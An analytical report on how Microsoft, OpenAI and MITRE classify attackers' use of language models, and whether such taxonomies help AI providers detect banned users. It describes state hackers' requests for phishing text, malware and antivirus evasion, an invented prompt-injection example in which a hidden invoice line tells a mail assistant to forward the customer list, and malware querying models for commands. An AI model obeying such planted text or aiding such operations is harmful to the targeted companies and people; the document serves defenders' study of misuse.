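# Taxonomies of how attackers use language models, and whether they help AI providers detect misuse

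## Indicators, behaviours and what an AI provider can see

Taxonomies of language-model misuse list the ways hackers, fraudsters and propagandists use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most borrow security analysts' existing terms for attackers' behaviour. Microsoft and OpenAI published nine labels of this kind in February 2024. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains the field's standard catalogue of attack techniques, has since added entries on AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) classifies 832 banned accounts using that catalogue.

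A shared taxonomy lets two companies compare findings on the same kind of attacker. Using it to detect attackers is harder. A company that runs a model (a provider) can ban an account, but the person behind it can usually open another one from another address. If the provider could recognise how that person works, opening a new account would help them much less. Security analysts have pursued the same idea on ordinary computer networks for more than a decade.

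### One operation at three levels

In an invented example, a small criminal group wants to get into the network of a shipping company in Rotterdam. One member finds an accounts clerk's name on the company's website. The group registers a web domain one letter away from a real customer's, rents a server, and sends the clerk an email in good Dutch about a disputed invoice, with a link. The clerk clicks the link, downloads a zip archive and opens the file inside, which installs a program that lets the group control her computer remotely.

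The operation leaves traces: the lookalike domain, the server's IP address, the sender's email address, and the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. Analysts call these indicators of compromise, or just indicators. A defender who knows them can search for and block them. But the group can replace all of them in a few days and write to a different shipping company.

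The group's method is likely to outlast its domain and server. Analysts describe method in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The tactic in Rotterdam is initial access, a first foothold in the network. The technique is spearphishing (a deceptive email aimed at a chosen person) with a link. The procedure is this group's version of that technique, with the misspelt customer name, the disputed invoice and the zip archive. *Tactics Techniques and Procedures*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, treats the three as increasingly detailed descriptions of one behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead defines a tactic as why the attacker acts and a technique as how.

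In MITRE's version, the label depends on the attacker's purpose, so an analyst who sees only the email has to guess which label applies. If the link had led to a form asking which bank the company uses, an email with the same wording would belong under a separate entry, *Phishing for Information*.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1, with appendices full of indicators. The security analyst David Bianco thought almost nobody was using them well. Defenders were passing around the long list of domain names and paying little attention to an appendix on the behaviour of more than 40 of the group's tools. On 1 March he published the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks traces higher the more trouble attackers have when defenders can detect and block them. He extended it six days later in *What Do You Get When You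 Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013).

Hashes, which Bianco added in a 2014 revision, are at the bottom. They identify files extremely accurately, since two different files almost never share a hash, but changing a single bit of a file produces a new one. IP addresses come next, and an attacker who uses an anonymising service such as Tor may change address without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because someone has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

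Network and host artefacts, the distinctive marks that an attacker's activity leaves in traffic or on a machine, are halfway up the pyramid. Bianco's example is a scanning tool that sends websites a name containing a stray space or semicolon. If a defender blocks that string, the attacker has to work out how the tool was detected and fix it, which takes some effort even though the fix may be trivial. Tools are the next level up. An attacker who can no longer use a tool must find or write a replacement and then learn to use it.

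TTPs are at the top, where the defender detects the behaviour whatever software carries it out. For example, intruders often reuse login credentials copied from a computer's memory, and a defender can look for that reuse in Windows logs without knowing which program did the copying. Bianco ranked TTPs highest because an attacker blocked at this level has to "learn new behaviors", which takes more time than anything else on the list. He reasoned that an attacker blocked in this way across many methods must either give up or start again from scratch. In his second post, he also considers the defender's effort. Tracking hundreds of short-lived IP addresses takes the defender a lot of work, and attackers can evade it with almost none. Detecting behaviour takes a lot of work to set up but only a modest amount afterwards, and the attacker has to make a new effort each time they relearn.

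This argument rests on a practitioner's experience, without measurements. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, nonetheless made it the starting point for MITRE's work on detections that are hard to evade. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, kept Bianco's order but added a second scale, on which precision falls as pain rises. A hash identifies one file, but a pattern of behaviour may also match innocent people, so the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate activity that a detector wrongly flags, tends to rise with each level. Paine and colleagues call for more research on how steeply it rises.

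Paine and colleagues also defend the use of traces that are easy to change, because attackers do not always bother to change them, and some are lazier than others. British officials and their industry partners circulated a list of nine hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domain names for finding APT33, a group that security firms consider state-sponsored. There is also less data on behaviour. In January 2023 the open exchange AlienVault held about 5.4 million file hashes, about 27,000 malware families and 631 groups, which Paine and colleagues count as combinations of TTPs.

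### How an ATT&CK entry is built

Defenders need a list of behaviours before they can detect them. MITRE's list, ATT&CK, grew out of an experiment in catching intruders on part of MITRE's own network. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) report in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part covering company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to that month's release notes (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE's staff draw mainly on published reports of real attacks, so a behaviour that nobody has reported is likely to be missing.

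The Rotterdam email falls under MITRE's *Phishing* entry for spearphishing links, T1566.002. T1566 is the identifier for phishing in general, and 002 marks the variant with a link. The entry's tags give the tactic (initial access) and the systems on which the technique works. Its description explains the method and its variations, such as web addresses that use lookalike characters or links that trick the reader into granting an application access to an account.

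The procedure examples come next. There are dozens of them, and they are the evidence that attackers really do this. Each is tied to a named group, campaign or piece of malware and to a published source. For example, APT29 sent links to a zip file with malicious contents, and APT-C-36 sent links that seemed to lead to an urgent notice from a government institution. Five mitigations follow, including email authentication and staff training.

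The last part, on detection, was general advice until 2025, when MITRE replaced it with structured "detection strategies", as described in its *Updates* (2025). MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing Links* (2025) contains four detection methods for different systems. One looks for a sequence of events: an email with a link arrives, the mail system records a click, and within a short period set by the defender, the browser starts a program that browsers do not normally start. All the logs this method uses belong to the organisation under attack.

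Strom and colleagues warn against raising an alert for every behaviour in the catalogue. For example, the catalogue has an entry for viewing a computer's network settings because intruders do this with ipconfig, a standard Windows command. Technicians also run ipconfig all day, so an alert each time would be excessive. Strom and colleagues also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

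### The victim's view and the provider's view

If the Rotterdam group had used a language model, the shipping company and the model's provider would each have a partial record of what the group did, and the two records would barely overlap.

| Step | What the company can record | What the provider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the clerk | Perhaps a visit to its website | A request to work out who handles invoices |
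| Writing the email | Nothing | Drafts, corrections, the language of the prompts |
| Building the remote-control program | Nothing | Requests to write or repair pieces of code |
| Delivery and click | The email, the link, the download, a new program starting | Usually nothing |
| Control of the computer | Logins, outgoing traffic, the file and its hash | Usually nothing, unless an AI agent issues the commands |
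| Throughout | Addresses that contact its network | Account and payment details, connection addresses, working hours |

An AI provider can see more of an attacker's preparation than the target company can. Bianco observed in his second post that an attacker who studies a company through public documents held elsewhere leaves no trace the company could see. If the attacker asks a model to do this research, the provider has a record of it. The provider sees even more when the attacker uses an agent, a model that acts through other software, because the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues and the results that come back) pass through the provider's systems.

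One case shows how the two records fit together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose Chinese-speaking users asked for polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, in several languages, and then for small changes of tone and regional wording. They also asked for help with code that would let a remote server send encrypted commands to a computer. The security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had seen the same activity as phishing messages and malware. Details of the code overlapped with malware that both firms had described. In at least one instance, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An email address therefore helped link the two records, even though it is the kind of easily changed trace that defenders should not rely on, according to Bianco's ranking.

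Without such a link, the provider often has to guess at the consequences. In another case from the same year, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking developer of password-stealing software and stated that it could not verify anything he did off its platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propagandists who uploaded their own work reports to ChatGPT, including plans for backup accounts on Facebook. Victims rarely see such reports, but OpenAI's investigators still had to look at public posts on X to learn whether the campaign had worked. Most of the posts they found had drawn little or no visible response.

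Providers therefore combine the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic, for example, bases an actor's risk score on activity across its chatbot, coding tool and API, and on threat-intelligence indicators, some of which come from public sources.

### Four premises

For a catalogue of behaviours to help a provider catch attackers who keep changing accounts, four things have to be true:

1. The provider can observe the behaviour.
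2. Analysts label it consistently.
3. It separates attackers from legitimate users.
4. It is costly for the attacker to change.

AI providers already see only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity rarely stays on one platform and that some actors use different models at different points in their work. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that by the following year attackers would run models on their own machines, where no provider can see them. Not all attackers have done so, since OpenAI was still banning Chinese operators in June 2026, but the company also reported that China's strategy for such operations favours locally run Chinese models. Even a banned account may not contain enough detail to assess an attacker's techniques thoroughly. Anthropic's 832 accounts were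 the ones that did, according to a company statement in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

Consistent labelling is difficult even with a full record of an intrusion. One procedure can span several techniques, and Strom and colleagues tell analysts to choose the broad technique when a report is too vague for the narrower one. Two accounts of the same event can therefore receive different identifiers. A provider's analyst often sees a request for code but not what the code later did, and must then infer the tactic, which is the attacker's reason for acting.

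The third premise is subject to the ipconfig problem. Sundar (2024), in *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders*, calls such behaviours "ambiguous techniques", meaning that the traces they leave are not enough to establish malicious intent. Much of what providers see is ambiguous in this way. OpenAI puts translation, code changes and website building in a "gray zone" and looks for patterns across many interactions. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, so a user who submits a fraudulent message may well be its intended victim.

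Bianco's ranking assumes that intruders must retrain to change their behaviour, but some habits visible to a provider are much easier to drop. After online discussion settled on the long dash as a mark of AI writing, one scam network that OpenAI disrupted apparently either asked the model to leave the dashes out or deleted them by hand. Deeper habits may be harder to change, such as a Korean-speaking cluster's practice of giving each account a single job and working in narrow windows of time. But a language model might also shorten any retraining, since an attacker whose usual method fails can ask it for another.

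## The nine labels Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2024

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft described how five hacking groups linked to governments had been using OpenAI's models. An appendix to its post listed nine "LLM-themed TTPs", short labels for ways to use a language model in an attack. Microsoft offered the list as a shared vocabulary for tracking misuse and designing countermeasures. It was working with MITRE to fit the labels into ATT&CK or ATLAS, a companion catalogue mainly of attacks on AI systems.

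| Label | What the attacker uses the model for | Groups given the label (of five) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering useful intelligence on technologies and possible vulnerabilities | 4 |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts that could serve an attack, or getting help with basic scripting and web technologies | 5 |
| LLM-aided development | Developing tools and programs, including malware | 0 |
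| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and communicating, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them | 3 |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding weaknesses in software and systems | 1 |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads, the code that does the attacker's work on a target's machine | 0 |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour or traffic | 1 |
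| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round controls such as two-factor authentication and CAPTCHAs | 0 |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations | 0 |

Four of the nine labels are not based on any actual case. Microsoft drew the list partly from the five groups and partly from "other potential misuse of AI", so it presumably expected attackers to do these four things eventually. That is a reasonable way to prepare, but it gives analysts little information. The description of "LLM-directed security feature bypass" is a single sentence, with none of the examples that come with an ATT&CK entry.

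When a label had cases, Microsoft sometimes based the definition on one of them. It defines social engineering as translation and communication "likely to establish connections or manipulate targets", which repeats word for word its description of what one Chinese group did. Microsoft gave two other groups the same label for requesting phishing content, which the definition does not mention. The scripting definition includes a specific task from a North Korean case, "programmatically identifying certain user events on a system".

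### What the five groups asked for

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, using Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China.

| Group | What it asked for | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Russian military intelligence) | Explanations of satellite communication protocols and radar imaging; basic scripts for handling files and selecting data | Reconnaissance; scripting |
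| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Names of think tanks and experts on North Korea; text probably meant for spearphishing; an explanation of Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft support tool; basic scripts and help with web technologies | Reconnaissance; social engineering; vulnerability research; scripting |
| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built; code for collecting web data and for emailing information out of a system; ways to disable antivirus software | Social engineering; scripting; anomaly detection evasion |
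| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Research on technologies and vulnerabilities; scripts; translations and messages; advanced commands for controlling a system after a break-in | Reconnaissance; scripting; social engineering; operational command techniques* |
| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Information on intelligence agencies and notable individuals; fixes for coding errors; ways to hide things within an operating system; translations of technical papers | Reconnaissance; scripting; operational command techniques*; technical translation and explanation* |

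\* Label missing from Microsoft's appendix.

Most of these requests are mundane. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's research questions to using a search engine and thought Forest Blizzard was exploring what a new technology could do. When Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked potentially malicious, the model declined.

Both companies judged the effect on attackers to be small. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. Its companion publication, *Cyber Signals*, called the groups' activity "incremental early moves". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published the same day, similarly concluded that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. OpenAI had tested this earlier with outside security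 experts.

Those judgements date from early 2024. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, noted in *Hacking with AI* (2024) that there was no evidence yet of language models completing several phases of an attack without human help. The nine labels fit that period, since each names a kind of help for a human attacker and none covers a model that carries out most of an attack itself.

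### How Microsoft and OpenAI found the accounts

Microsoft's threat intelligence team tracks more than 300 groups, 160 of them state actors, along with the online identities and servers they use. The team started from infrastructure it had already tied to known groups, gathered the activity it could see there, and shared it with OpenAI. OpenAI looked for the same groups on its own platform and closed the accounts it identified. Neither company reported finding these accounts through suspicious prompts or specified which traces connected them to the infrastructure.

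Infrastructure is low on Bianco's pyramid, but it was enough to find these five groups. Microsoft assigned the labels afterwards, when it sorted the requests of users it had already identified, so the labels did not lead to the detection.

This method could easily miss a group that connected from new addresses unrelated to its known servers. Microsoft also chose the five groups as a sample because it thought they best represented the behaviour the industry would need to track. The number of groups under each label is therefore poor evidence of how common each use was among attackers.

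The meaning of a request also depended on who made it. An engineering student might ask how radar imaging works, but Microsoft treated the question as reconnaissance because it came from a Russian military intelligence unit active in the war in Ukraine. Neither company reported how often ordinary users made requests like those of the five groups, so nobody could say how well the labels would detect misuse.

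OpenAI's later cases often began with outside information too. Tips led the company to all three hacking groups covered in its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). In May 2024, for example, a source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending OpenAI employees malicious emails disguised as a ChatGPT user's requests for help. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that used it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), an industry partner's tip also led the company to a set of accounts with possible links to North Korea.

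One investigation did begin inside OpenAI. In June 2025 OpenAI described ScopeCreep, a malware campaign run by a Russian-speaking operator. The operator signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI credited its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with catching the activity anyway. It did not explain how the process works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses behavioural labels.

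### Where the labels overlap

Labels can help a provider compare cases, even if it finds attackers by other means, if analysts apply them consistently. Microsoft's list makes this difficult, most obviously with code, because scripts are small programs that attackers use as tools. "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques" covers writing scripts, "LLM-aided development" covers building tools and programs, and "LLM-advised resource development" also covers "tool development", along with planning. A short program that copies passwords out of a browser could go under any of them. Microsoft gives no rule for choosing, such as the length of the code or whether it works on its own.

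Reconnaissance and vulnerability research also overlap, since Microsoft's definition of reconnaissance includes gathering intelligence on "potential vulnerabilities". The definition is too narrow for some of Microsoft's own cases. It mentions only technologies and vulnerabilities, yet Microsoft applied the label to Emerald Sleet for looking up experts on North Korea and to Salmon Typhoon for asking about notable individuals.

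One problem is that the list mixes two kinds of category. Reconnaissance, evasion and security feature bypass are attackers' goals, while scripting and development are kinds of work a model can do towards almost any goal. Microsoft calls every entry a TTP, but its list has only one level, whereas ATT&CK separates tactics from techniques. A script that gets past a CAPTCHA fits both security feature bypass and scripting, and the list has no rule for whether to use one label or both.

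The two labels missing from the appendix add to the confusion. "LLM-refined operational command techniques" meant advanced commands and deeper system access for Charcoal Typhoon, but an interest in certain file types and in concealment for Salmon Typhoon. OpenAI described Salmon Typhoon's request more plainly, as research into common ways to hide processes on a computer. That sounds much like evasion, the label Crimson Sandstorm received for wanting code that would avoid detection. The other missing label, "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation", covers Salmon Typhoon's translations of technical papers. The appendix mentions translation only under social engineering, so an analyst restricted to the nine labels would have no good label for translating a paper just to read it.

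In an invented example, a user pastes in a 30-line Python script that checks a list of web addresses for servers running an outdated version of a file-transfer program and saves the results. The script crashes on the fourth address, and the user asks why. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned wanting to add the script to a larger scanning program.

- An analyst who goes by the help the model gave, which was to repair a script, would choose "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques".
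- An analyst who goes by what the user is building, a scanning program, would choose "LLM-aided development".
- An analyst who goes by what the user wants to know, which is where the weak servers are, would choose "LLM-assisted vulnerability research".

All three choices fit Microsoft's definitions. If three providers each chose a different label, they could see the same group make the same request, and one would report more scripting, another more tool development and the third more vulnerability research. A detector trained on examples from all three would be given contradictory labels. Recording all three labels would avoid this problem, but only if every provider did it. If the user is an administrator checking her own company's servers, none of the labels should apply, because she is not attacking anyone. Analysts would need to know more about her to recognize that.

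### OpenAI's later tables

In its February 2024 post, OpenAI described the five groups in plain words, without using Microsoft's labels. By October 2024, it was publishing tables that matched each hacking group's requests to a label. The heading over the labels was "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which could suggest that MITRE had adopted them, but OpenAI explained in the accompanying text that Microsoft had proposed them for ATT&CK.

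The October tables contain requests that closely resemble the invented one. SweetSpecter asked how to search for versions of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, that had a serious known flaw, and OpenAI filed this under reconnaissance. CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacks on industrial equipment, asked to scan a network for exploitable vulnerabilities, and OpenAI filed that under vulnerability research. OpenAI also put one of SweetSpecter's requests for help with code to send text messages automatically under scripting, and another, about debugging code in a larger text-messaging framework, under development. OpenAI may have chosen between these two labels by the size of the project, but it gave no such rule, and it classed work on an extension for a cybersecurity tool as scripting.

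OpenAI and Microsoft also classified similar requests differently. Microsoft had classified Emerald Sleet's interest in Follina as vulnerability research, but OpenAI classified SweetSpecter's questions about specific CVE numbers (the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws) as reconnaissance. Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together on the original cases, so companies with less contact would probably differ more.

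OpenAI soon added a label that was not among the nine, "LLM-assisted post compromise activity", for requests from CyberAv3ngers about things an intruder might do after breaking in. These included how to copy the file in which Windows keeps password data and how to get at user passwords on a Mac. The label covers much of what Microsoft had meant by "operational command techniques" in Charcoal Typhoon's case.

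For potential victims, the descriptions of the requests are more useful than the labels. CyberAv3ngers asked for lists of industrial routers and electricity companies in Jordan, and for the default passwords of particular devices. OpenAI also learned that the group might exploit software that earlier public reports had not mentioned. A Jordanian power company could use those details to decide which equipment to check, but it could not do so from the label that covers them all, "LLM-informed reconnaissance".

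In the same report, OpenAI used a separate scheme for the infrastructure of STORM-0817, an Iranian group that was developing Android malware. It classified a web domain under the tactic "Acquiring assets", a technique for acquiring domains, and a more specific procedure. Microsoft's list lacked these levels, and OpenAI kept the single-level labels for what the group asked ChatGPT.

OpenAI was still using the labels in February 2025, when it called them "previously proposed" extensions to ATT&CK and applied them to eight kinds of request from the accounts with possible North Korean links. One kind, a mixture of scripts for remote connections and for disguising web code, received two labels. OpenAI labeled another, a request for code to get past security warnings, as development, even though Microsoft's list has a label for bypassing security features.

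In June 2025 OpenAI extended the labels to job fraud. People whose methods resembled known North Korean schemes had used ChatGPT to write false résumés and answer interview questions, which OpenAI labeled social engineering. They had also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, which OpenAI labeled anomaly detection evasion. Both labels are sensible, although Microsoft wrote the list with hacking in mind.

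The same report introduced two more labels in a case about Chinese hacking groups. "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" referred to using a model to extract IP addresses and computer names from pasted text. "LLM-Advised Strategic Planning" referred to asking questions about government identity checks and telecom networks. These questions look very much like reconnaissance.

By October 2025 OpenAI had reworded some of the labels. "LLM-supported social engineering" became "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", and "LLM-informed reconnaissance" became "LLM-Assisted Reconnaissance & Discovery". Microsoft never defined words such as "supported", "informed" and "directed", which might seem to indicate how much the model contributed, and OpenAI gave no reason for replacing them. More seriously, "Infrastructure Profiling" now covered building infrastructure, including the servers and network tunnels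 that a Russian-speaking malware developer wanted to use.

Command and control, the means by which attackers direct the machines they have infected or taken over, gives an idea of how far the labels drifted. OpenAI classified five requests of this kind under four labels within about a year:

| OpenAI report | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Building Android malware and the server that controls it | LLM-aided development |
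| June 2025 | Moving a control server to more robust software | LLM Aided Development |
| June 2025 | Controlling a fleet of Android phones to post on social media | LLM Enhanced Scripting Techniques |
| October 2025 | Building control servers and network tunnels | LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling |
| October 2025 | Writing or repairing an encrypted control channel | LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting |

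The requests differ, and each label may be justified. But searching the tables for a single label would miss most of the attackers working on command and control. The tables are also unsuitable for counting, because OpenAI presented several of them as samples, and the ScopeCreep table includes the same request about Windows antivirus settings twice in slightly different words.

Two of Microsoft's nine labels, security feature bypass and resource development, do not appear in any of OpenAI's tables for hacking cases in these four reports, and Microsoft had no case for them either.

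OpenAI may have stopped using the labels after October 2025. That month, it used tables of them for only two of its three hacking cases and described the third, a group of Korean-speaking malware developers, without labels. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to recruit American officials and analysts through a fake consulting firm. The firm's emails would easily have fitted the social engineering label, but OpenAI did not use it. For scams, it used three stages of its own: the ping (first contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two influence operations, again without the labels.

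These omissions do not prove that OpenAI has abandoned the list. Neither 2026 report has a case about breaking into computers, and OpenAI had never used the labels consistently for anything else. In 2025, for example, it labelled the job fraud but not a Chinese operation that approached people under false identities to collect intelligence. OpenAI has also republished some of its cases as separate web pages, and the older labels still appear in *SweetSpecter* (2024) and on the page about ScopeCreep.

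## Where MITRE's catalogues place attackers' use of AI

Microsoft wanted its nine labels to become part of ATT&CK or ATLAS. MITRE has since added entries on attackers' use of AI to both catalogues, but it names and divides these uses differently than Microsoft does. Both catalogues also have separate entries for attacks on AI systems.

In the Rotterdam example, the group uses AI as a tool if it asks a chatbot to draft its email about the disputed invoice. If the shipping company has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, and the group hides a line of text in the invoice telling the assistant to forward the customer list, the assistant is the target. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The group could also do both, for example by asking the chatbot to write the hidden line.

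In the first case, the attacker is the provider's customer, and the provider can ban the account. In the second, the customer is the shipping company, which needs protection, and the attacker may have no account at all. A count of "AI attacks" that combines the two therefore poorly measures how much a provider's own users misuse its model.

### What ATLAS covers

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen are versions of the tactics that ATT&CK had until April 2026, such as reconnaissance and initial access. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to ATLAS. MITRE rewrote most of the definitions it took from ATT&CK to focus on AI. For example, an attacker at the discovery stage is trying to figure out "your AI environment".

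| ATLAS tactics | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Defense Evasion, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, Impact | Reach, study, control, steal from, damage or get past an AI system |
| Execution, Persistence | Run code or keep a foothold by means of "AI artifacts or software", which could include ordinary programs |
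| Resource Development, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access | Pursue general aims that do not depend on AI, such as stealing passwords |

The cases Microsoft described in 2024 fit these definitions badly. Reconnaissance in ATLAS means gathering information about the target's AI system, which rules out Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea. Defense Evasion means avoiding security software that uses AI, so Crimson Sandstorm's request for ways to disable antivirus software would count only if that software used AI.

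MITRE's practical work on ATLAS has a similar emphasis. MITRE (2026) describes a project that helps defenders practise against simulated attacks, and its first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

### The exceptions in ATLAS

A few ATLAS entries do treat AI as the attacker's tool. The broadest is Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), which covers attackers who obtain a model to help with any part of an operation. PromptRiskDB's *Generative AI*, a third-party copy of the entry, lists malware, deepfakes and malicious commands among the things attackers could make. The entry fits awkwardly under its parent technique. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* describes attackers adapting what they obtain "to aid in targeting a particular AI-enabled system", but a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a love letter is not targeting such a system.

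Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) is a narrower technique, in which the attacker has a model write the commands for an attack. The example in ATLAS is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025. LAMEHUG prompts a language model for commands during the attack, whereas ordinary malware arrives with its commands already written. According to PromptRiskDB, which also reproduces this entry, APT28 used LAMEHUG with a model hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard, is one of the five groups in Microsoft's 2024 post.

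Having a model write commands during an attack can help the attacker adapt to an unfamiliar computer. The victim may notice only a connection to a popular AI site, which can pass for normal traffic, while the company that runs the model could in principle read the prompts. ATLAS also allows for malware that uses a model already on the victim's systems. If that model belonged to an outside provider, the provider would see suspicious requests from a legitimate customer and would have no attacker's account to ban.

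PromptRiskDB's copy lists no defences against the technique and places it under AI Attack Staging, which MITRE defines as preparing an attack on a target AI model. That definition does not fit the LAMEHUG case, because the model was helping the attacker.

The exception most directly relevant to account bans is AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005), which MITRE added in March 2026. Some businesses resell access to AI models, spreading their customers' requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms. Attackers use these services to generate malicious commands and phishing messages, or to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers at scale. Some of the accounts behind the services are stolen. A single account may carry requests from several unrelated people, most of whom may be harmless, and any one attacker's requests may be scattered over many accounts. MITRE warns that this mixture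 makes malicious activity difficult to detect and block.

Another exception, SesameOp, involves an AI company's servers more than its model. SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer, and its makers sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Zenity, a security company, contributed the case to ATLAS, which led to a new technique called AI Service API. Because the attackers used OpenAI's service as a relay, a search for people asking a model for hacking help could easily miss them.

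### How ATLAS grades its evidence

In September 2025 MITRE began grading ATLAS techniques by the evidence that they work:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked on a realistic AI-enabled system, either in a demonstration or in an exercise by a red team, security staff who play the part of attackers.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

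Generative AI, Generate Malicious Commands and AI Service Proxies all have the top grade. Similar grades would have improved Microsoft's list, because readers could have seen immediately that no case supported four of its nine labels.

MITRE needs only one incident to grade a technique "Realized", so the grade doesn't show how common the technique is. A low grade may only mean that nobody has documented the behaviour. For example, MITRE grades the use of journals and conference papers to prepare an attack as "Feasible", although some attackers have almost certainly read them.

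### ATT&CK's entries on AI

ATT&CK has had an entry on attackers' use of generative AI since 2024. Y-Security's copy of the entry, *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives its creation date as 11 March, less than four weeks after Microsoft published its labels. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE unveils ATT&CK v15 with upgraded detections, analytic format, cross-domain adversary insights* lists it among the additions in v15, which MITRE released on 23 April.

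MITRE's description includes many of the same uses as Microsoft's list. The copy in Positive Technologies' *T1588.007* mentions reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering, payloads, vulnerability research and ways of disguising malicious code. Microsoft had labelled these uses separately, but MITRE made them examples within one entry. The technique itself is obtaining access to an AI tool, and MITRE filed it under resource development, alongside obtaining malware and exploits.

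An attacker who tries a chatbot once would therefore get the same identifier as one who relies on it every day for a year. MITRE was also slow to add cases. Y-Security's copy of a version last modified in October 2025 has one procedure example, the North Korean group Contagious Interview, which appeared to have used AI to make images and other content. By then Microsoft and OpenAI had publicly described many more groups using AI.

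MITRE described particular uses of AI in more detail in ATT&CK v19, released on 28 April 2026. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers attackers asking a model about their targets. Generate Content (T1683) covers producing material to use in an operation, with one sub-technique for written content and another for audio and video. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains that T1683 applies whether attackers make the material by hand, get it from someone else or use AI. LAMEHUG received its own entry (S9035) in ATT&CK's list of malicious software, and D3 Security describes it as the first malware known to have queried a language model in live operations.

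The next release, v20, came out on 13 October 2026 with what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". "AI-focused" presumably refers to attacks on AI systems, and "AI-enabled" to attacks that use AI. Rees counts nine additions in v20, including AI prompt injection, in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. MITRE's totals for company networks also rose by nine between the April and October releases (five techniques and four sub-techniques), although not all nine necessarily concern AI.

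ATLAS had covered prompt injection because its target is an AI system, but ATT&CK had already touched on it in v19. The list of v19 changes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, includes a passage on attackers who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. Each catalogue now covers some of the other's subject matter, and LAMEHUG appears in both. A provider that wants a list of the ways its own users might misuse its model has to pick out the relevant entries one at a time.

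### T1682 and the provider's view

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes attackers asking a model to find people or organisations to target, or to research a target's staff, technologies and business relationships. Attackers also use models to find contact details for phishing and to gather damaging information for extortion. This activity happens largely on AI providers' own systems.

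The entry gives two examples. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts as targets for spearphishing. Microsoft, which calls the group Emerald Sleet, had described much the same behaviour in 2024 as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". APT42, an Iranian group, used language models to look for official email addresses for its target lists and to research potential business partners.

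MITRE offers little help with stopping any of this. It says preventive controls cannot easily do so because the activity happens outside the organisation's defences. It recommends defences that do not depend on "atomic indicators", which are single traces such as an IP address.

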